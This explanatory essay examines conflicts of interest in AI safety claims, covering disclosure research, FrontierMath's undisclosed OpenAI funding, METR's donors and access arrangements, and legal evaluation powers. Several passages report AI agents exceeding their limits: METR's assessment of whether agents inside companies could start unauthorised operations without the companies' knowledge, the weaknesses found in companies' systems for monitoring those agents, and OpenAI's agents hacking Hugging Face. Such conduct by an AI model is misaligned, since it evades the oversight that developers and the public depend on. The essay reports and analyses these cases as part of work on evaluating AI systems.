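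Cain gives two explanations for why advisers exaggerate more after disclosing a conflict of interest. They may expect listeners to discount their advice, and inflate it to compensate. They may also feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned, which he calls moral licensing. Either could affect an AI researcher who declares a company grant, but only if the researcher expects the audience to notice it.

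A later replication of the house experiment again found that advisers gave more biased advice after disclosing. It found little or no effect on the listeners' guesses, but the combined results of the two experiments showed that disclosure cost listeners money. *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms* (Sah, 2019) reported several studies in which disclosure could make advice more or less biased, depending on whether advisers thought the custom in their setting was to put clients or themselves first. *Effect of physician disclosure of specialty bias on patient trust* (Sah, Fagerlin and Ubel, 2016), a study of doctors at work, found that those who told patients about their bias towards their own specialty recommended its treatment more strongly.

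Another experiment shows how hard it is to ignore a number from a biased source. Cain and Moore asked 112 students to estimate quantities such as the population of the United States, then about 281 million, after showing them a figure that was 50% too high or too low. Some students also read a warning that whoever supplied the figure wanted them to answer too high, or too low. The students' answers shifted towards the figures they had seen, and the warnings made no significant difference. An executive who puts the risk of catastrophe at 1% may likewise influence people who know whom he works for.

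Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that the experiments in which disclosure helps are often unrealistic because they make it too clear that the adviser is deliberately lying, whereas a biased expert usually believes what she says. Hagendorff and Meding take the harmful effects of disclosure seriously but still want AI researchers to publish transparency statements, since without them readers have no chance to adjust for conflicts of interest.

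### When disclosure raises trust

Disclosing a tie can also make an expert look better. Sah, Malaviya and Thompson (2018), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as an expertise cue*, ran one field study and five experiments with blogs. Readers trusted the blogger more when a post contained a short, clear disclosure among its other content. Cain illustrates a possible reason with a patient whose doctor says that a drug's maker funds her research. The patient may admire her openness or take the funding as proof that she knows the drug well. AI researchers' ties can work the same way. The title "Google's chief scientist" shows who pays him and also makes him sound like the best person to ask.

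*Conflict of Interest Disclosure With High-Quality Advice* (Sah and Feiler, 2020) reports six experiments, with 1,766 participants, on advisers who had a conflict of interest but gave good advice. Participants had enough information to see that the advice was good, yet disclosure still made them more eager to change advisers. Sah and Feiler call this the disclosure penalty. It was smaller when participants learned that the conflict was outside the adviser's control. If that holds for AI, people may think worse of a professor who sought out consulting work than of one whose university signed a deal with a company.

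Sah and Feiler also found the opposite effect. When advice went against the adviser's interest, disclosure revealed the sacrifice and increased trust. In their example, a patient's father demanded a neck scan that she didn't need, and the emergency doctor refused, explaining that he would have earned more by doing it. The overall change in trust depended on which effect was stronger. This suggests that people can recognise when someone speaks against their own interest, but only if they know what that interest is. An engineer who warns about her employer's model therefore has reason to disclose that she owns shares in the company.

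The person who reveals the tie also matters. In another six experiments, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that disclosure lowered trust in the advice but could increase the pressure to follow it, because listeners felt obliged to help the adviser. The pressure was weaker when someone else revealed the conflict. This pressure probably has little effect on newspaper readers, but it could affect a legislator who meets a company's scientist in person. A committee's staff could reduce it by explaining the scientist's ties beforehand.

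### The missing experiment on AI

The closest comparison comes from research on food. John Besley of Michigan State University and his colleagues described to participants a plan to study the health risks of genetically modified food or trans fats, and randomly varied who would carry it out. The options were all 15 combinations of a university, a government agency, a non-governmental organisation and a large food company. According to Lab Manager's *Public Skeptical of Research If Tied to a Company*, people found it hard to see the research as legitimate when a company took part, even one with a good reputation. But participants judged only a plan, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have believed the study's findings.

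Prissé, Mussagulova and Ho varied the description of an AI company and asked people how much they trusted it (*Transparency and Public Communication Foster Trust in AI Companies*). People put more trust in companies that explained their technology clearly, sought public feedback and followed outside standards. Technical performance mattered less, because participants assumed the technology worked well enough for their purposes. The experiment compared companies only with one another, so it can't show how much less people would believe a company than a university.

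Researchers could test this by showing each participant one short statement about a new AI model, without revealing the purpose of the study. Half the participants would read that tests found little risk of the model helping someone build a weapon, and the other half that tests found a serious risk. The researchers would attribute the statement to the developer, a university team with no company money, a university team with a company grant, a government institute or an unnamed source. Participants would then estimate the chance that the model was dangerous, and separately rate the source's honesty and competence.

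The most useful result would show whether the developer's name weakens the warning as much as it weakens the reassurance. If it weakens only the reassurance, people are considering which claim serves the developer's interest. If it weakens both equally, they are discounting everything the company says. If participants' estimates have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, the researchers would need about 800 people in each of the ten groups to detect a five-point difference between the two effects.

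### Distrust of motives and of competence

People can distrust experts because they suspect the experts' motives or because they doubt that the experts know enough. Disclosing funding addresses only the first reason. Someone who thinks nobody can predict what AI will do has just as much reason to doubt an independent professor as a company-funded one.

*Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) compared US adults' views of AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general, using a national panel surveyed between 2023 and 2025. Respondents rated each group on credibility, prudence, lack of bias, willingness to correct mistakes, and benefit to society. AI scientists had the worst overall rating, mainly because respondents thought AI science was causing unintended consequences, which the survey counted under prudence.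 So suspicion of bias isn't the main reason people rate AI scientists lower than the other groups, though they may still think AI scientists are biased. Political ideology predicted views of AI scientists much less well than views of the other two groups.

*Trustworthy artificial intelligence and ethical design* reports on interviews about an AI tool to support decisions during childbirth. Almost all the interviewees associated university researchers with public benefit and private companies mainly with profit. *Public perception of scientists* cites a 2016 figure, from before the current AI boom, that 40% of Americans had a "great deal of confidence" in the scientific community, compared with 18% for major companies. A scientist who works for an AI company belongs to both groups, and these figures don't show which reputation matters more to the public.

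*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) comes closer to separating doubts about companies' willingness to make AI safe from doubts about their ability to do so. The survey asked whether people trusted the creators of large language models to put safety over profits, and whether they trusted an AI's creators to control all its current and future versions. But the analysis averaged these answers with those to a general question about trust in companies, so its overall measure cannot show which kind of distrust is greater. Publishing separate results for the first two questions would show this.

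Polls taken after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 mostly measure fear of AI. The pollster David Shor, quoted by Mowshowitz in thezvi, reported that 64% of US voters thought it very or somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival, and 80% thought the same about widespread job losses in the next five to ten years. He said the importance voters attached to AI had risen as much in one week as in the whole previous year, though AI still ranked only 22nd of 39 issues. Mowshowitz also describes a poll in which people preferred politicians to the heads of AI companies as holders of power. The quoted posts give no sample sizes, dates or full question wording, so the exact percentages may be unreliable. The polls also don't show whom voters believed. People may have become more worried because insiders such as Coxon warned them, or because they saw what the agents had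 done.

### The cost of too much distrust

Kesselheim and colleagues worried that the doctors in their study were too sceptical of company-funded trials. The doctors discounted rigorous and weak trials by about the same amount, but the researchers thought a trial's credibility should depend more on its methods than on its funder (quoted by the Petrie-Flom Center, 2012). Kesselheim told MDedge that the scepticism could slow advances in care.

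The Incidental Economist's *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures* partly defends doctors who discount company-funded trials. A company can withhold data or leave a bad trial unpublished, and readers can't detect either from a summary of a well-run trial, so some discount makes sense even for rigorous work. But examples of company misconduct don't show how large the discount should be, or that other funders are free of bias. The article notes that three of the study's nine authors had received payments from drug companies or their trade association, but doesn't treat the payments as a reason to doubt the study.

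The same dilemma arises with AI, but ignoring a company expert's warnings would do more harm than ignoring her reassurances. In the earlier example of 1,000 AI systems, 200 of them dangerous, the expert warned about 110, and 70 of those were dangerous. If a government can inspect only 110 systems, it will find about 22 dangerous ones by choosing at random and 70 by following her warnings. Ignoring her reassurances does less harm because each one only slightly lowered the chance that a system was dangerous.

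People who dismiss every industry warning as marketing are making the more harmful mistake. Mowshowitz argues that companies trying to spread fear would not discourage their own staff from talking about it. His argument depends on an undocumented claim about pressure on staff, but people don't need to settle whether a warning is marketing before checking it.

*Conditional Values* (2026) cites Busuioc and Maggetti's proposal that governments aim for calibrated trust, based on accountability and demonstrated trustworthiness, rather than maximum trust. It also argues that trust in companies, regulators and scientific experts should be measured separately. For AI scientists, pollsters would also have to distinguish company scientists from university scientists, and their warnings from their reassurances.

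## What makes a company's safety claim checkable by outsiders?

Outsiders can check a safety claim only if somebody who doesn't depend on the company could discover that the claim is wrong and say so in public. That depends on who pays the outsider, who grants access to the evidence, who decides what to publish, and what the company can do to an outsider who embarrasses it. In the weakest arrangement, the only safeguard is that researchers declare their ties to the company.

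### Declaring a tie

Since 2020, NeurIPS has asked authors to declare a paper's funding and any related financial interests outside it. Hagendorff and Meding found hardly any such statements in papers from earlier years. *Nature*, *Science* and similar journals also ask for these declarations, but the 2026 study of social media papers found that many authors leave ties out.

In an October 2025 paper, Bak-Coleman and colleagues did a rougher check on one company. Meta's research blog lists more than a thousand people who have received its grants or fellowships, but the publication database OpenAlex contained only 472 papers by independent academics that acknowledged Meta funding. This comparison can't give a rate of non-disclosure because it sets people against papers, and recipients needn't acknowledge Meta in work it didn't fund. Still, a thousand researchers together usually write far more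 than 472 papers.

Some authors thanked a company for funding and declared in the same paper that they had no competing interests. Bak-Coleman and colleagues suspect that these authors weren't hiding anything and that researchers regard such ties as irrelevant to their work. If so, a rule that lets authors judge which ties are relevant will fail with those least aware of being influenced.

They would leave less of that judgement to authors. They suggest that journals audit past papers for undeclared ties, ask authors and reviewers about their interests more than once, and share a database of those interests so that honest people don't forget to declare them. An author who still failed to disclose could face retraction, and a reviewer could lose the right to review. They also note that authors are inconsistent about declaring special access to company data. If journals treated such access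 as a tie, declaring it would reveal some of the dependence that researchers can have on a company even without its funding.

They also want technology journalists to routinely ask scientists whether they have received industry funding or resources. This takes almost no effort and may be their most useful proposal for judging general reassurances about AI, because a professor who tells a newspaper that the danger is small does not fill in a disclosure form.

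Even a complete declaration seldom includes the amount of funding. Princeton CITP found that some computer science conferences list their sponsors without amounts, while others publish only a range. A "Platinum" sponsor of one 2021 database conference could have given anything from $16,000 to $31,999. A professor who declares "funding from Google" may have had one travel grant or may run a laboratory that would close without the company's money. Readers would learn more from the company's share of the laboratory's budget than from its name, though people often misjudge how far to discount a declared interest even when they know the details.

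### Outside authors and company data

Some companies go further and let academics study their products. Around the 2020 US election, university researchers worked with Meta staff to study the effects of Facebook and Instagram on politics. The team registered its hypotheses and planned analyses in advance, which is meant to stop researchers from choosing the analysis that gives a convenient answer.

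Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe how much control Meta kept over the research. The two academic leaders already had ties to the company, they could recruit only people who had taken part in an earlier Meta project, and Meta had to approve every experiment. The project's independent observer called this "independence by permission". Registration constrained the academics, but it couldn't stop Meta from changing what they were measuring. During the study, the company introduced 63 temporary measures against harmful content, which reduced how much of it users saw. The published papers didn't mention the effect of these measures, so reviewers couldn't take it into account.

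Researchers in the earlier project, Social Science One, waited almost two years for data. They had published several papers before anyone discovered that the data left out nearly half of the users whose political preferences were known. Nothing suggests that Meta left them out on purpose. But the researchers had no other source to compare the data with, so they couldn't have caught the error sooner even if they had suspected one.

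Outsiders may also struggle to see that a company uses different standards for good and bad news. In the election study, people who left the platform voted for Donald Trump 2.6% less, a result that had a 1.5% probability of arising by chance if there was no effect. After a correction for the number of outcomes tested, that probability rose to 7.6%, and the researchers treated the result as not significant. Such corrections are good practice, but Meta's own researchers had used a 10% cut-off in a study of the platform's benefits for well-being, and even the corrected result would have met that standard.

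Unlike with social media, outsiders can test some specific reassurances about AI without permission, because anyone can question a released chatbot and publish its answers. They need an agreement with the developer to test a model that the company uses only internally, or to inspect the training data or the systems that monitor the company's own AI agents.

### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI, a non-profit research group, introduced in November 2024 to test AI models. More than 60 mathematicians contributed. Epoch kept most of the problems unpublished so that AI companies couldn't train their models on them. On 20 December OpenAI announced a model called o3, which it said had solved about 25% of the problems. The same day, Epoch added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support.

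A month later a contractor for Epoch who writes as Meemi objected, in a post titled *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, that many contributors had known nothing about this. Epoch confirmed the main points in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned the 300 core problems, owned them, and had the solutions to all but 50, which Epoch was still finalising. Epoch could test any company's model and publish the score, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

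The contract also required OpenAI's consent before Epoch could name it publicly. Epoch asked for consent before the November launch and received it shortly before the o3 announcement. Epoch could have told all the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, but it told only some of them. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch said Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell them. *Epoch AI Faces Criticism Over OpenAI Funding Transparency for FrontierMath* reports a claim by Carina Hong, a mathematics student, that six contributors might have reconsidered taking part if they had known.

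Besiroglu said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train models on the problems. Several commenters replied that the larger risk was that a company holding the answers could run the test on dozens of experimental versions of a model and keep whichever scored best. The final score would then overstate the model's ability, even if nobody had trained it on the problems.

In January 2025, nobody outside OpenAI could show that o3's 25% score on a math benchmark was honest, though it may have been. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* quotes Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, as saying that he believed the score but that Epoch couldn't vouch for it until it had tested the model on problems whose answers OpenAI didn't have.

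A check using 50 such problems can detect only fairly large differences. A model that can solve a quarter of problems of this kind would solve between 7 and 18 of the 50 about 95% of the time. If OpenAI's access had raised the score from 10% to 25%, the check would probably have revealed it, but a rise from 20% to 25% would have been too small to distinguish from chance variation.

In April 2025 Epoch tested the public version of OpenAI's o3, which scored about 10%. Epoch suggested that the gap from OpenAI's announced score might exist because OpenAI had used a stronger setup or more computing power, or because Epoch had since enlarged the problem set. The test didn't show that OpenAI had lied, but it did show that customers shouldn't expect the announced performance from the product they could buy, a kind of gap that also matters for safety claims.

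Epoch has since become more open about its finances. *Funders* lists every donation to Epoch of at least $70,000, including about $48 million since 2022 from the foundation Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Epoch also lists its work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, though without the amounts, and says that it invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor stocks. Two of the OpenAI projects date from 2026, and one was an audit of the FrontierMath data. Our World in Data, which publishes the scores, now mentions OpenAI's funding beside them.

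OpenAI's influence came from its contract, which gave it the benchmark's answers and a say over when the public would learn of its role. The size of its payment was probably not the main problem. One commenter on Meemi's post estimated from job advertisements that the whole benchmark cost between $400,000 and $2 million, a small sum compared with Epoch's donations. Readers would have learned little from a funding declaration that left out the contract's terms.

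### An evaluator that refuses company money

METR began as a team at the Alignment Research Center, run by former OpenAI researcher Paul Christiano, and became a separate organisation in 2023. Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026) notes that METR's founder, Beth Barnes, had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, and that its staff include other former employees of the companies it evaluates. One of them is Tom Cunningham, the economist who left OpenAI in the dispute over its research on jobs.

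METR says that it has never accepted funding from AI companies and that it can't take donations from employees of the leading developers. Barnes wrote earlier, in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, that METR was open to gifts from company employees who weren't senior decision-makers, as long as such gifts made up less than half of its funding. METR still accepts large amounts of free model use from the companies, which it needs for evaluations and its own research.

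Apollo Research, by contrast, argues in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators should be fairly paid for their work and that the field should model itself on larger, well-established industries. Paid evaluators don't need to please donors, and a developer that profits from a model can reasonably bear the cost of testing it. But financial auditing is the obvious precedent, and in the experiments by Moore and his colleagues, auditors leaned towards whichever side they imagined had hired them.

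An evaluator that refuses payment from AI companies avoids financial pressure but still depends on them for access. METR is unusually frank about this in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without the companies' knowledge. The companies let METR use their most capable internal models, read the models' unedited reasoning, and see confidential information about how staff used and monitored them. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started small unauthorised operations, but couldn't have made them hard to shut down.

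The companies had no right to approve that conclusion, although some earlier agreements had required METR to submit evaluation reports for approval. But they could remove confidential information about themselves, and METR mentioned a removal only if it considered the removal highly relevant to the conclusions. A company could also withdraw silently at any point before approving the use of its information. METR says that it needed good relations with the companies and that this affected how hard it pushed back on removals. A reader commenting on the published summary argued that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

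If companies can silently withdraw from a safety assessment, the published report can mislead readers even if every word of it is true. Suppose ten companies join, four of them have a serious problem, and two of those four withdraw. The report covers the remaining eight, of which two, or 25%, have the problem, although the rate among the original ten was 40%. If the evaluator revealed how many companies had started, readers would know that the original rate was between 20% and 40%.

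METR also tried not to invite comparisons between companies. This is understandable, since a company that expected to come last would be less likely to take part. But it makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether METR treats some companies more gently than others, which became an issue a few months later.

### The dispute over METR's donors

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei suggested METR to evaluate AI companies from the inside. Two days later, on 14 September 2026, the writer Kevin Bass accused METR of a conflict of interest in a post on X that drew nearly five million views. "The evaluator is on Anthropic's payroll," he wrote. Bass (2026) argued that Dustin Moskovitz's Anthropic shares, worth more than $7.7 billion, made up most of the portfolio of the foundation Good Ventures. Good Ventures was the main funder of a network of organisations around Anthropic, including those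 that fund METR. He concluded that METR could not risk damaging Anthropic.

Moskovitz replied that the shares were all in his foundation and did not benefit him personally. That answers a charge of enriching himself, but this wasn't Bass's main point. A foundation can still make larger grants if its shares become more valuable. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, replied that the shares had not gone to his organisation. Coefficient Giving is legally separate from Good Ventures, its founding partner.

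The financial evidence is thinner than Bass's post suggests. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* did not try to verify the accusation, but it describes the latest available tax filing for Good Ventures. The foundation reported $10.1 billion in assets and named hundreds of publicly traded stocks. It grouped its private investments into general categories, so Anthropic doesn't appear by name. Bass's figure is the top of an estimated range. *Forbes* had estimated that Moskovitz and his wife had donated a stake of up to 0.8% in Anthropic, which would be worth up to $7.7 billion at the company's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion.

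The shares may not make up most of the portfolio either. If the $10.1 billion in the filing included the Anthropic stake at $500 million, an estimate *Forbes* gave in late 2025, revaluing the stake at $7.7 billion would bring the foundation's total to $17.3 billion. Anthropic would then make up about 45% of the portfolio. That is a very large holding in one company, but the 45% figure uses the highest estimate and assumes that nothing else in the portfolio changed.

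METR's published list of supporters names neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient Giving, though it ends with "many others". It does include the Survival and Flourishing Fund, through which Jaan Tallinn, an early Anthropic investor, gives money. This connects METR to Anthropic much more directly than the chain Bass describes, and METR disclosed the funding itself. But METR doesn't say how much each donor gave, so outsiders can't tell whether the fund supplied a large or trivial part of the $71 million METR raised in the six months to August 2026.

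Bass's claim that METR is on Anthropic's payroll is literally false, because METR takes no money from Anthropic. But some of METR's donors would probably be poorer if Anthropic failed. It is unclear how strongly this influences METR, partly because the same donors fund it out of fear of AI and would not want an evaluator that overlooked danger. METR has also published unwelcome findings about Anthropic. In March 2026, one of its staff spent three weeks attacking the company's systems for monitoring its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. A METR employee and a colleague from another group did the same at OpenAI that October, with a similar result.

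METR could settle much of the argument by publishing each large donor's share of its income, as Epoch does with donations, but it may not always be free to do so. According to *How we protect confidential information* (2026), METR sorts sensitive information into six levels of secrecy, and the policy covers information about funding.

### Evaluators inside the company

In October 2026, Anthropic began giving METR what it calls employee-like access. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, which carries a Reuters report, describes the terms. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged documents or the design of the models. The table compares these terms with those of the two earlier arrangements.

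| | FrontierMath, 2024 | METR's assessment of four companies, early 2026 | METR inside Anthropic, from October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays the outsider | OpenAI | Donors, with free model use from the companies | Donors, with free model use from the companies |
| Who holds the evidence | OpenAI, except for the answers to 50 problems | The companies, which share models and confidential information | Anthropic, which opens most internal systems |
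| Who decides what is published | Epoch, but OpenAI had to agree to be named | METR, after companies remove confidential details | METR, which can publicly dispute any removal |
| How the company can limit the work | It owns the problems | It can withdraw silently | It can decline to renew an eight-week agreement |

The biggest improvement is that Anthropic can't veto publication of METR's findings on risks, incidents or safety practices. It can require narrow redactions, but METR can say publicly that it disagrees with one without revealing what it covers. Anthropic can therefore no longer make METR appear to agree with a misleading report. The companies didn't offer this readily. Reuters had reported earlier that week that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers published because they feared losing trade secrets.

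Most evaluators get less freedom than METR. Anthropic plans three levels of access. At the lowest, an evaluator investigates a narrow question and needs approval to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that is reviewing Anthropic's assessment of biological and chemical weapons risks, is at this level, though Anthropic says it may expand SecureBio's rights later. If a company can block reviews, the public can learn little from a favourable one about how many unfavourable ones it blocked. Readers need to know an evaluator's level of access to judge how much weight to give its endorsement.

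In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the first two conditions. The third is harder to meet, because METR uses free tokens (the units of text by which companies charge for model use) from Anthropic and other developers for its everyday research. If it paid for them with donors' money, it would be more independent but have less to spend on staff.

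Some security specialists doubt that such a small team can do the job. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects the team to spend most of its time keeping up with the documents it can now see, and points out that large banks have teams of resident examiners. John Strand, who owns another security firm, called the arrangement exactly the kind of oversight people had been asking for. Both could be right, since six people can find real problems in the areas they have time to examine and leave the rest unexamined.

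Krell's comparison with banks also shows that payment may matter less than who chooses the examiner. The US agency that supervises national banks gets most of its funding from fees those banks pay. But a bank can't reward a lenient examiner with another contract because it doesn't choose its examiners, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI do choose theirs. In the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, companies promised to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, but a company can keep that promise with an evaluator it chooses.

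Companies have good security reasons to limit access. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its systems. It believes they reached nothing sensitive. But every organisation with inside access to an AI company is another place from which someone could steal the company's secrets, including information about dangerous capabilities. This risk may justify a developer's refusal to give ten evaluators access, but it is a much weaker reason to stop one secure evaluator from publishing a conclusion that contains no secret details.

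Common standards would make it easier to tell these cases apart. According to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025), its staff contributed to AEF-1, a standard covering the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations. In October 2026 METR also proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about what evaluators couldn't see. Private interviews could uncover worries that employees hesitate to express in public.

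### When the law grants access

An evaluator with legal powers doesn't need the company's goodwill. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts. It can require the developer to provide access, including to source code, and fine a developer that refuses. This addresses the problem METR describes, because a company can't silently withdraw from an investigation or stop inviting an examiner it dislikes. But some of the risk shifts to the Commission, which can be slow, can lack technical staff, and is also subject to lobbying.

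The same law sets up a scientific panel to advise the Commission and warn it about dangerous models. Its members must be independent of any AI developer and must publish a declaration of their interests. The UN's scientific panel on AI, which the General Assembly created in 2025, relies more on disclosure. Its members serve in a personal capacity and must declare financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest.

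Excluding people with conflicts of interest protects a panel better than having them disclose those conflicts, but it can leave the panel short of expertise. In Abdalla and Abdalla's survey, only 10 of 135 AI professors clearly had no past or present tie to a large technology company. A panel that disqualified anyone who had ever taken company money would struggle to find members who knew the most advanced systems well. A rule against current salaries, shares and grants would exclude far fewer people. The panel could still hear company employees as witnesses and check their claims independently.
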